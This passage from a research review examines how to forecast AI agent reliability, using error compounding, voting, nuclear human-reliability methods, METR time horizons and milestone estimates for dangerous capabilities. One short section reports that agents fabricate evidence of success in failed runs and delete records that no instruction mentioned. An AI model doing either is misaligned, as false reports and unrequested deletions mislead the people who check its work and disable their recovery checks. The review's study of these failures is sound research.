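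This is better evidence that a run can drift, but an off-path call is not always an error. An unusual but valid approach may need several such calls in a row, and a difficult part of the task could cause several detours without one causing another. Lee also acknowledges that an unobserved factor could affect both which tools a run uses and whether it succeeds.

Systems that try to predict failure during a run can also score well by detecting how hard the task is, rather than whether the run is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) scores predictors by the probability that a failed run receives a higher risk rating than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. Published predictors often score 0.85 to 0.94. But a predictor given only how often each agent failed each task, with no information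 about the current run, scored up to 0.945. When the comparison was between attempts by the same agent at the same task, predictors given only the early part of a run scored 0.50 to 0.55.

Current monitors can tell little from an attempt's early steps about whether it will fail. The strongest evidence that errors cause further errors is still Sinha and colleagues' experiment, because they inserted the errors themselves. But the task was artificial, and the reasoning models they tested did not show the effect.

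### Checking and voting at each step

Instead of relying on an agent to recover, a developer can try to catch each error before the next step. The simplest method is to check every result and try again if it fails the check. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, work out when this is reliable. If the check rejects an attempt with probability at most r, the agent may try each step R times, and at most a share w of accepted results are wrong, the chance of completing N steps correctly is at least

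[(1 − rᴿ) × (1 − w)]ᴺ

In their example, a check rejects half of all attempts, 0.02% of accepted results are wrong, and the agent has up to 12 attempts at each of 100 steps. The agent then succeeds at least 95.6% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. Allowing more attempts reduces the risk of running out but does not make accepted results more accurate. If 1% of accepted results are wrong and no later step repairs them, the agent completes all 100 steps correctly at most 37% of the time, however often it retries.

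Voting can replace the check. In 2025 Meyerson and colleagues used it in a system called MAKER to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The puzzle requires moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, using three pegs and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each call to the model covers one move and shows only the current position, so the model cannot be influenced by reading its earlier errors. The system repeats each call until one answer is k votes ahead.

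If each vote is independently right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At 99% accuracy per vote, requiring a lead of three votes results in about one wrong move in 970,000, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the million moves without an error. Requiring a lead of four reduces the rate to one in 96 million and raises that chance to 99%, and it takes about four calls per move. Each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate by about 99, so very long chains need only slightly more voting per step.

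Voting lowers accuracy when the model tends to repeat an error, as it did for the three voting computers that were each right less than half the time. If the right answer to a step gets 40% of the votes on average and a single wrong answer gets the rest, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the winner must lead by three votes, and 2% when it must lead by ten. A task with one such step and 99 perfect ones has an average accuracy of 99.4% per step, but it will usually fail.

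Pushkin and Abbé found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. OpenAI's o4-mini made few errors on any move of Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping it was nearly perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. GPT-5.2 had similar hard moves in a larger version of the puzzle. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle:

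| Pieces on each side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

LEAD first samples a move several times and accepts it if all the answers agree. Otherwise, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and LEAD decides the disputed move by vote. Looking ahead made o4-mini slightly worse on easy moves but better on the hardest ones, perhaps because a bad move leads to visible contradictions later. LEAD would still accept an error that the model makes every time, because it looks ahead only when the answers differ.

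The hard moves mostly differed between models, so votes from several models might catch more errors than repeated votes from one. Using several models would not help with problems that every model gets wrong, such as the 17 in MATH-500 that none of the 67 models solved. A forecaster needs the accuracy on each kind of step, especially the least accurate kinds, to predict how much voting will help.

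## Methods from human reliability analysis

Nuclear safety analysts face a similar forecasting problem with human operators. A crew following an emergency procedure may skip a step, misread a gauge or turn the wrong switch, and may not notice the error in time. *Human reliability analysis* estimates how likely the crew is to fail. Its best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in Sandia National Laboratories' 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*.

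THERP multiplies success rates, as the product rule does. But analysts first adjust each rate for the operator's working conditions, dependence on other errors, and the chance that somebody corrects an error.

### From a procedure to a probability

Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, describe the method step by step for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst visits the plant and questions operators until he or she could almost do the task unaided. The analyst then splits the procedure into small actions and lists the likely errors. An operator may omit an action or do it wrongly, for instance by choosing the neighbouring switch.

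Tables in the handbook give each error a *nominal* probability, its rate under ordinary working conditions. An experienced operator skips a given step of a long written procedure 1% of the time, or 0.3% if the procedure has boxes to tick and the operator uses them properly. The probability of misreading a number is 0.1% on a digital display, 0.3% on a dial, 0.6% on a chart recorder and 1% on a graph.

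Analysts call the conditions that change these rates *performance shaping factors*. Moderately high stress doubles the error rate for a single well-defined action, such as turning a switch, and multiplies it by five for work that involves decisions or tracking several things at once. Protective clothing doubles the rate again, because heat and discomfort make people hurry.

An *event tree* combines the results. It branches at each possible error, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the paths that end in failure. In one of Bell and Swain's exercises, an operator tests an emergency diesel generator and must then set it back to start automatically. The operator can forget this in three ways:

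- Ignore the written procedure (5%) and forget the step (5%): 0.25%
- Use the procedure but not its tick boxes (95% × 50%) and skip the step (1%): 0.48%
- Use both properly (95% × 50%) and still skip the step (0.3%): 0.14%

The total is about 0.9%, mostly from careless use of the procedure, which a list of the procedure's steps would have left out.

The list of possible errors also depends on the equipment. In one exercise, an operator must restore two motor-operated valves, one manual valve and a switch after a pump test. If the controls are well arranged, the written procedure has three possible errors of 0.3% each, for a total of about 1%. If the controls are badly labelled and spread out, and the manual valve tends to stick, the same procedure has ten possible errors, for a total of about 3%.

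### A reactor emergency worked through

Bell and Swain's main example follows a crew about an hour after a small leak of reactor coolant. They found 27 possible errors in the control-room part of the response. The engineer responsible for the plant's systems judged that 16 of these would do no serious harm and set two aside for separate study. The table shows the other nine:

| Possible error | Ordinary conditions | Under stress | Not caught by a second operator |
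|---|---|---|---|
| Skip monitoring of pressure and temperature | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.02% |
| Misread pressure on a chart recorder | 0.6% | 3.0% | 1.55% |
| Misread temperature on a digital display | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Misread the pressure-temperature graph | 1.0% | 5.0% | 2.63% |
| Skip the start of cooling | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.02% |
| Skip the response to a falling water tank | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.02% |
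| Misread the tank level | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.76% |
| Choose the wrong valve switches | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.10% |
| Turn the valve switches the wrong way | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.10% |
| **At least one of the nine** | **5.1%** | **15.3%** | **8.2%** |

Stress triples the total. The second operator then roughly halves it, because Bell and Swain assume that this person, who is also directing a colleague by telephone, will catch about half of the first operator's errors. If the two operators erred independently at the same rates, the total would be 0.5%. The dependence assumption therefore changes the total about 17-fold, more than any other input to the analysis.

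An alarm that sounds when the tank is nearly empty gives the operator another chance to recover. The operator has a 5% chance of missing it, assuming that ten alarms in all are sounding. The alarm cuts the uncaught rate for the sixth error from 1.02% to 0.05%, but the total only from 8.2% to 7.3%, because it doesn't affect the other eight errors. A digital pressure display and a clearer graph would reduce the total further, to 4.2%. Such comparisons are one of the method's main uses, because they show which improvement is worth paying for even if the absolute rates are somewhat wrong.

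Bell and Swain recommend leaving recovery out of the first calculation. If the risk is acceptable without it, the analyst can stop there.

The final figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. The handbook gives most nominal rates an uncertainty factor of three in either direction, and these ranges are based on judgment. In a small event tree that Bell and Swain use as an illustration, every error has a probability of 1%, with a range from 0.3% to 3%. The tree includes several chances of recovery, so overall failure requires a series of errors. The probability of overall failure is 0.02%, with a hundredfold range from 0.002% to 0.2%, compared with a tenfold range for each error.

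### Five levels of dependence

THERP has a formula for how much one failure raises the probability of the next. If an operator would fail the second action with probability N when the two are unrelated, the probability after a first failure is:

| Dependence | Probability of a second failure | If N is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% |
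| High | (1 + N)/2 | 51% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

All five formulas have the form N + d(1 − N), where d is the degree of dependence: 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. In the reactor example, the operator under stress skips the monitoring step 2% of the time. With high dependence, the second operator fails to catch the omission with probability (1 + 0.02)/2, or 51%, so the step is skipped without being caught 1.02% of the time.

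Analysts choose the level by judging how closely two actions are linked, for example by sharing a step in the procedure or a place on the control panel. Herberger and Boring point out that the levels do not cover the range of possible dependence consistently. No level falls between 50% and 100%, for instance. The formulas also cover only positive dependence, so an analyst who thinks one error makes the next less likely has to estimate the effect directly.

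The choice of dependence level matters most when the second action is a check on the first, as with backups that share a cause of failure. If each action fails 1% of the time, the probability that both fail is 0.01% if the failures are independent and 0.5% under high dependence.

THERP's authors assigned the values of d without a documented technical basis, according to Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, and analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park propose to estimate d from experiments instead. If people who failed the first action went on to fail the second with probability c, then

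d = (c − N)/(1 − N)

They applied this to student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. For eight pairs of actions, d ranged from 20% to 100%. None of these estimates is precise, because for each pair a student failed both actions in only one or two of 12 to 16 trials.

The estimates are probably also too high. Yang and Park set N to 0.1%, a standard value for trained operators, because they assumed that the students' own failure rates already included the effects of earlier errors. But some actions were hard for the students. They failed one of them in a third of all trials, and in 53% of the trials in which they had already failed a particular earlier action. Setting N to one third gives a d of 30% for this pair, but setting it to 0.1% gives 53%, because the difficulty of the action is then counted as dependence.

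IDHEAS-DEP, a newer method from the NRC, keeps independence and complete dependence but changes how analysts treat the cases in between. They identify how the first failure changes the situation in which the crew attempts the second action, then adjust the performance conditions to match. For example, if the first error leaves the crew short of time, analysts would count that as time pressure on the next action.

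### HEART and SPAR-H

Two simpler methods need less detail about the task. HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, dates from the 1980s. The analyst picks a general type of task with a base error rate G, then adjusts it for each adverse condition i:

P = G × [(M₁ − 1)A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1)A₂ + 1] × …

Mᵢ is the largest factor by which condition i can multiply the error rate, and Aᵢ is the analyst's judgment, from 0 to 1, of how much of that effect applies. HEART's base error rate for restoring a system by following a procedure is 0.3%, and a shortage of time can multiply it by up to 11. If the analyst judges that 40% of that effect applies, the factor is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5 and the error rate is 1.5%.

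SPAR-H, which the NRC published in 2005, uses only two base rates: 1% for diagnosing a problem and 0.1% for carrying out an action. The analyst rates eight conditions, including stress, complexity and the quality of the procedures, and multiplies the base rate N by the product M of their multipliers. Several bad conditions can push the result above 100%. When three or more conditions are adverse, SPAR-H therefore uses

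P = N × M / [N × (M − 1) + 1]

With multipliers of 5, 5 and 10, M is 250. Simple multiplication would turn a 1% diagnosis error rate into 250%, whereas this formula gives 72%. The formula is equivalent to multiplying the odds of failure, N/(1 − N), by M.

The NRC's step-by-step guidance for SPAR-H adjusts for dependence and then applies a minimum value. Analysts often set a minimum because multiplying many small probabilities can produce an absurdly low number if the analysts have overlooked a common cause.

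### Predictions tested against simulator crews

Bell and Swain acknowledged that most of the handbook's rates were extrapolations from tasks outside nuclear plants, and that nobody had strictly validated its models.

The International HRA Empirical Study later compared analysts' predictions with what crews did. Fourteen licensed crews worked through easier and harder versions of simulated accidents at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Teams of analysts received information about the scenarios, the plant and the crews. Before seeing the results, they used a variety of methods to predict how likely the crews were to fail at particular actions, and why.

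Some teams were reasonably good at telling the hard actions from the easy ones. The teams' probability estimates were much less consistent, often differing by a factor of ten or more for the same action. In a follow-up study at a US plant's training simulator, several teams used the same method on the same actions. Their estimates still differed, largely because they disagreed about what the crews would find difficult. Formulas cannot remove this disagreement, because analysts make these judgments before they calculate anything.

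Fourteen crews are also too few to check a low error rate. The chance that all 14 succeed is 87% if the true error rate is 1%, and 99% if it is 0.1%. The simulator studies could therefore test the ranking of actions and the estimates for very hard ones, but could hardly test most of the small error probabilities in THERP's tables.

### Putting an AI agent in the operator's place

Some research uses a language model as the analyst in human reliability analysis. The system in *KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes a description of a human task and has four AI agents examine the task, its context, the thinking it requires and the time limits. It then looks up a base error rate in an NRC data collection, and a human expert reviews the result. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also covers AI tools that monitor operators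 for signs of fatigue or overload. The operator is a person in both cases, so neither work provides error rates for an AI agent doing the job.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams of AI agents fail. Two of its failure types closely resemble dependence between human checkers. Agents built on similar models may share weaknesses, and agents may agree with one another's mistakes instead of judging independently. The paper offers ways to test for these problems, but notes that the field has no established standards or mature practices.

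THERP's adjustment for conditions is a natural way to repair the transfer premise, since it starts from an error rate measured elsewhere and corrects it for the actual job. Nuclear analysts usually have to guess the size of this correction, but AI testers can measure it by running the same step a thousand times with a tidy inbox and a thousand times with a crowded one. For the commonsense questions in AgentCoMa, adding irrelevant numbers raised the average error rate from 12% to 19%, which multiplies the odds of failure by 1.7. It is safer to apply the correction to the odds than to the error rate, because multiplying by five would push many of an agent's error rates above 100%.

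The same condition can affect some steps much more than others. When GPT-4o received ten writing instructions instead of one, its average odds of failing an instruction rose by a factor of 2.8. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to follow five other coding instructions in addition to a limit on line length, its odds of breaking that limit rose by a factor of more than a thousand. THERP has separate stress multipliers for simple and demanding tasks, but two categories would not have predicted this difference. A general correction might still predict averages well, as Vasileva's curve for the number of instructions did, but be badly wrong for the step that decides whether the task succeeds.

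Conditions may also interact. A tester should run some trials with both a crowded inbox and an outdated rate sheet before multiplying the factors for the two conditions. If the combined effect is much larger than the product, the tester should use a separate factor for the pair in the forecast.

Dependence levels are most useful for judging how much to rely on a second agent. Suppose a checking agent misses 5% of the errors that testers plant in invoices at random, but 40% of the errors that the first agent makes. Yang and Park's formula gives a d of (0.40 − 0.05)/0.95, or 37%, which is between THERP's moderate and high levels. If the first agent gets 5% of invoices wrong, 2% will go out with an error, compared with 0.25% if the checker missed only 5% of the first agent's errors. The two agents may tend to miss the same errors, or the planted errors may be easier to see. Either way, a test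 with only planted errors would underestimate the share of invoices that go out with an error by a factor of eight.

Self-checking may be less reliable than THERP's high dependence level implies. At that level, the miss rate is near 50%, but agents in Rahman and colleagues' study missed about 86% of their first mistakes when nothing visible showed that something was wrong.

A minimum value would also be a sensible precaution for AI. The voting formula gives a rate of one wrong move in 96 million for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but that rate would be wrong if the model consistently misread even one position. A forecaster who has not tested for such positions has no good reason to report a rate that low.

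THERP also limits credit for recovery to cases where a specific event, such as an alarm or a second person's inspection, could reveal the error. In measurements of AI agents, too, programming agents often recovered because a failing test exposed the mistake. THERP's event tree also separates noticing an error from repairing it. In the reactor example, an operator who hears the alarm must still read the tank level correctly and turn the right switches. Agents working in a terminal usually noticed their mistakes but seldom went on to solve the task, so a forecast that treated every noticed error as fixed would be far too high.

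Bell and Swain estimate that sending a second operator to inspect the diesel generator's switch would cut the failure rate from 0.9% to about 0.05%, but they warn that checking ordinarily helps much less. They give the inspector a 5% chance of overlooking a wrong setting, because people tend to see the setting they expect. A reviewing agent that first reads a confident report of success might have a similar problem. Testers can find out by giving it the same records with and without the report.

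### Where the comparison with people breaks down

THERP's tables rely on operators changing slowly. The nominal rates apply to licensed staff with at least six months in the job, and the rate at which such people misread a dial is unlikely to have changed much since 1983. An AI agent's rates can change with the next model, so a handbook of nominal rates for agents could be out of date before it was finished. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, fixed a much larger share of its errors on desktop tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

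Agents also make different kinds of error from plant staff. THERP concentrates on skipped steps, misread instruments and wrong switches. Bell and Swain say analysts only occasionally consider actions outside the procedure, and they assume staff always do what they believe is best for the plant. An agent may delete a record that no instruction mentioned. It may also invent evidence of success, which Zhao and colleagues found in 26% of failed runs. A false report is especially damaging to this analysis because it can disable the recovery step that the event tree relies on.

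THERP is also strongest on tasks where people follow written rules, which is where agents need the least help. Most of its error rates describe such tasks, and Bell and Swain had relatively little data on errors of interpretation and decision-making. Much of the difficulty for the agents in AutomationBench lay in working out what to do. The NRC's newer IDHEAS-ECA method covers more of this difficulty because it models detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. These categories might help classify an agent's failures, but their human error rates would not apply.

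Finally, human error rates are averages over many people, and an operator's colleagues may not share that operator's bad habits. When a firm runs a thousand copies of one agent, every copy has the same weaknesses. If the agent misreads one supplier's invoice format, a nominal error rate of 1% could mean that it gets every invoice from that supplier wrong and all the others right. The average would be correct, but a clerk who checked a random sample of 50 invoices would have a 61% chance of seeing no errors.

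A firm could still reuse an event tree when it changes models, but it would have to measure the branch probabilities again. The possible errors, the conditions worth testing and the places where a check can catch a mistake depend partly on the job, so they may need only modest revision.

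## Task length, half-lives and failure rates

Human reliability analysis starts from a procedure that an analyst can split into actions, but nobody can list the steps of a job such as tracking down a software bug before doing it. If longer jobs contain more chances for error, a forecaster can instead use the time a skilled person would need as a proxy for the number of components.

### METR's time horizon

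METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined an agent's *50% time horizon* as how long humans take to do the tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. The agent's own working time does not count.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR collects the data. METR's 2026 test has 228 tasks, mostly in software, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Software engineers typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR averages the times of the successful ones. It uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that have no usable measurement. Each AI system attempts a task several times, and a program scores the results.

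METR then fits a logistic curve to each system's results. The curve assumes that every doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor. If h is the 50% horizon, the probability of success on a task of length t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b determines how steeply success falls with length. If b is 1, doubling the length halves the odds. That is close to the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 study, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

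*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the 2025 study.

Individual horizons are much less certain than these figures suggest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for those tasks were more often guesses.

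### A constant risk per minute

If an agent can do an eight-hour task, why can't it do a sixteen-hour one, which might be just two eight-hour tasks in a row? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The probability of success is then

P(t) = e^(−λt) = 0.5^(t/h)

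where λ is the hazard rate and h, the 50% horizon, equals ln 2 / λ. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, it should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

This model applies the product rule to equal stretches of working time instead of components. The forecaster does not have to choose how long the stretches are, because the model predicts the same chance of completing one 60-minute task as of completing all of six ten-minute tasks. The forecaster also does not need accuracies on isolated components, since the horizon is estimated from whole tasks. But the model assumes that an hour's work is equally hard in a short task and a long one.

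Ord fitted this curve to METR's results for six agents and found that it matched them about as well as the logistic curve did, with one fewer parameter. The model predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. The measured figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 25%, which is within the margin of error. If the hazard rate halves every seven months, horizons at every level of reliability should double at that rate. METR's measured doubling times were consistent with this, at 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 for the 80% horizon.

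Ord called this evidence only suggestive, because it included no formal comparison of the two curves. The tasks were also unusual in ways that might matter. A program could score all of them, none required dealing with other agents, and resource limits were loose.

Human results did not fit a constant hazard rate. People succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant rate predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better than AI agents at correcting their mistakes, or the human curve may combine people of different abilities.

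The exponential curve also fits reasonably well outside METR's test. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, examined 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 mathematical programming puzzles. They measured each puzzle's length by the times of its five fastest human solvers. When they grouped puzzles of similar length, the curve explained a median of 92% of the variation in the logarithm of the success rate. They point out that these puzzles often depend on one insight rather than a long, error-free derivation. An exponential decline therefore does not prove that the tasks are chains of steps.

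### A risk that seems to fall

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a *Weibull curve*, which allows the hazard rate to change as a task goes on:

P(t) = 0.5^((t/h)ᵏ)

The exponent k is the *shape parameter*. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises over time, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. With k at 0.6, the hazard rate drops by 24% each time the elapsed working time doubles.

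Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower hazard rates overall but no lower k. Hamilton suggests that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, whereas AI models make random errors throughout.

These results changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. The finding that k was significantly below 1 for every model convinced Ord. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, because the Weibull curve has an extra parameter.

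The curves agree at the 50% horizon but make very different predictions far from it. The table uses Ord's rounded figure of 0.6 for agents, and a logistic curve with b at 1:

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, agents (k = 0.6) | Weibull, people (k = 0.37) | Logistic (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the horizon | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.2% | 99.0% |
| 1/10 of the horizon | 93.3% | 84.0% | 74.4% | 90.9% |
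| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6.3% | 20.3% | 31.4% | 20.0% |
| 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 6.3% | 19.7% | 9.1% |

If the Weibull curve is right, the constant-hazard model overestimates success rates on short tasks and underestimates them on long ones. An agent with the same 50% horizon as a person would do better than the person on short tasks and worse on long ones.

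The data do not show whether the Weibull or the logistic curve is better, since each fitted better for seven of the 14 language models that Hamilton compared. The choice matters mainly for short tasks. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 27 hours, a constant hazard rate implies that it can do tasks with 99% reliability if they take a person up to 23 minutes. That limit falls to 16 minutes under the logistic curve and 84 seconds under the Weibull curve. The gap between the logistic and Weibull figures is even wider in the curves fitted to real models, about 20-fold according to Ord.

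The same uncertainty affects forecasts of when agents will become reliable. If horizons at every reliability level keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon will reach any given task length later than the 50% horizon, by about 22 months under a constant hazard rate and about 37 months under the Weibull curve.

More data on short tasks would help, but Hamilton estimates that comparing failure rates as low as 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks. Very easy tasks also strongly influence the logistic fit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that reasonable alternative assumptions cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

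### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

All these curves compare short tasks with different, longer tasks. Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves therefore cannot show how risk changes within a task. Ord (2025) had raised the same possibility in a footnote.

Suppose half of all tasks have a hazard rate of 0.1 per hour and the other half have a rate of 1.0 per hour, and neither rate ever changes. The average success rates on one-hour and four-hour tasks are

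P(1) = (e^(−0.1) + e^(−1)) / 2 = 64%

P(4) = (e^(−0.4) + e^(−4)) / 2 = 34%

A forecaster who fitted a single constant hazard rate to the one-hour tasks would predict a success rate of 0.636⁴, or 16%, on four-hour tasks. The true rate is more than twice as high, even though the hazard rate doesn't fall during any individual task. Runs on the hard tasks tend to fail early, so the runs that survive are mostly on easy ones. Among surviving runs, the average hazard rate falls from 0.55 per hour at the start to 0.12 after four hours. Varying item difficulty has the same effect here as it does on composite tasks, with hours in place of components.

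A Weibull curve through these two success rates has a k of 0.62, about the same as Ord's figure for AI agents. Differences between tasks could therefore produce the whole apparent decline in risk. More generally, Zhao proves that if tasks differ in difficulty by a constant factor, a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with any true k of 0.6 or more within each task, so the risk could be falling, constant or rising. The low k for people is equally ambiguous, because their results also combine people of different abilities.

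The average success rate on four-hour tasks of the same kind is 34% whatever the explanation, but the explanation matters to a user deciding whether to retry a failed task. In the mixture, a second attempt at a failed four-hour task succeeds 18% of the time, because the task is probably one of the hard ones. If all tasks of that length were equally hard, the second attempt would succeed 34% of the time.

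### Repeated runs and checkpoints

Repeated attempts at the same task can show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In the mixture, two independent attempts at a four-hour task both succeed 22% of the time. If all four-hour tasks were equally hard, the figure would be 12%. The differences are large in METR's data, where Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. They would expect roughly 60% if success depended only on the AI and the task's length.

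Zhao also uses repeated attempts to estimate whether risk rises or falls during a task. If the hazard rate within each task is constant, two successes at a two-hour task are as likely as one success at a four-hour task, because both require surviving the same total risk. In the mixture, each outcome has a probability of 34%. If risk falls during a task, the four-hour success is more likely, because its second half is safer than a fresh start. If risk rises, the two shorter successes are more likely.

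Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and found no evidence that risk falls. In an earlier release of the data, risk appeared to rise for all five leading models, which could happen if errors make later errors more likely. In the later release, risk also appeared to rise for three of the five leading models that had suitable runs. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, risk did not clearly rise for any of the ten leading models in that release.

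The comparison also depends on the first two hours of a four-hour task being as hard as a whole two-hour task. Testers usually cannot tell whether this is true from final results alone. They have to run the same task at two lengths and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

Zhao did this with chains of simple arithmetic. At each step, the model had to multiply the previous result by a number from one list and add a number from another. The small model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task had 48 steps. In three more comparisons with new chains, the longer task lowered accuracy on the first 24 steps by 10 to 14 percentage points. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, going from 48 steps to 96 lowered accuracy on the first 48 by 32 points.

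The extra errors need not be spread evenly. In one experiment, among runs that were correct through step 18, Qwen failed on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Most of Qwen's loss of accuracy came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. Accuracy recovered when Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task.

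The transfer premise fails here because the same steps are harder inside a longer task. Anyone who saw only the final results could mistake this for a risk that rises during a run. Risk did also rise within some of Zhao's runs, with failures accumulating faster in the second half, but the final results exaggerated the rise. The experiments used two small models and an artificial task, so they do not show how often longer tasks make the same steps harder in agents' work. It is also unclear whether long office tasks begin with longer documents than short ones do.

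### Minutes as a count of steps

The logistic fit assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AIs. Difficulty barely rose across tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did, on all 12 measures they used.

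Where difficulty stays flat as tasks get longer, minutes are a poor measure of the number of steps. If every two minutes of human work were one step that an agent completes 90% of the time, a 30-minute task would have 15 steps and the agent would complete it 21% of the time. With flat difficulty, the agent would still complete it close to 90% of the time. Some of the extra human time may go on reading or typing, which might add little risk of failure for an AI. METR's short tasks may also happen to be unusually hard for their length.

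The flat range mainly affects estimates for older models, whose horizons are 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models that Nguyen and Fithian examined, the new curves and the straight line nearly coincide. But they warn that new flat or steep stretches could appear at longer task lengths, and their data include no tasks longer than about 30 hours.

Errors in the human times add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR overestimates every task's length by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same, but a forecast for a job correctly timed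 at ten hours will be too optimistic.

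## Estimating rare successes from milestones

Fitting a time-horizon curve requires some successes, but developers also have to assess dangerous tasks that no tested system has completed, such as an AI agent setting up its own servers. If the true success rate is one in 10,000, a tester would need 10,000 full attempts on average to see one success.

### The milestone method

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues proposed the *milestone method*, which takes less testing. Testers divide the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. For each milestone, they run the agent several times from a prepared state in which the earlier ones are complete. They then multiply the milestones' success rates to estimate the success rate on the whole task.

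These rates are meant to be the factors of the chain rule, so the milestones don't need to be independent if the prepared states are typical of those the agent would reach by itself. The method also assumes that the agent can't finish the task without passing every milestone.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the original cases, a task called "Implement paper" with four milestones. Two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Multiplying the observed success rates gives zero, which is far too confident after so few runs. Phuong and colleagues instead began by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After ten failures, the average estimate of the success rate is then 1 in 12 for one milestone and about 1 in 20,700 for all four. They reported an upper bound, at 97.5% probability,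 below 1 in 2,700.

If a model had failed forty complete attempts instead, the same calculation would give an upper bound of 8.6%. The milestone bound is more than 200 times lower because of the multiplication, so it depends heavily on the assumptions that justify multiplying.

Risk analysts use similar arithmetic. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how often an attack succeeds by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, given success at the previous stage.

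### Less noise and more bias

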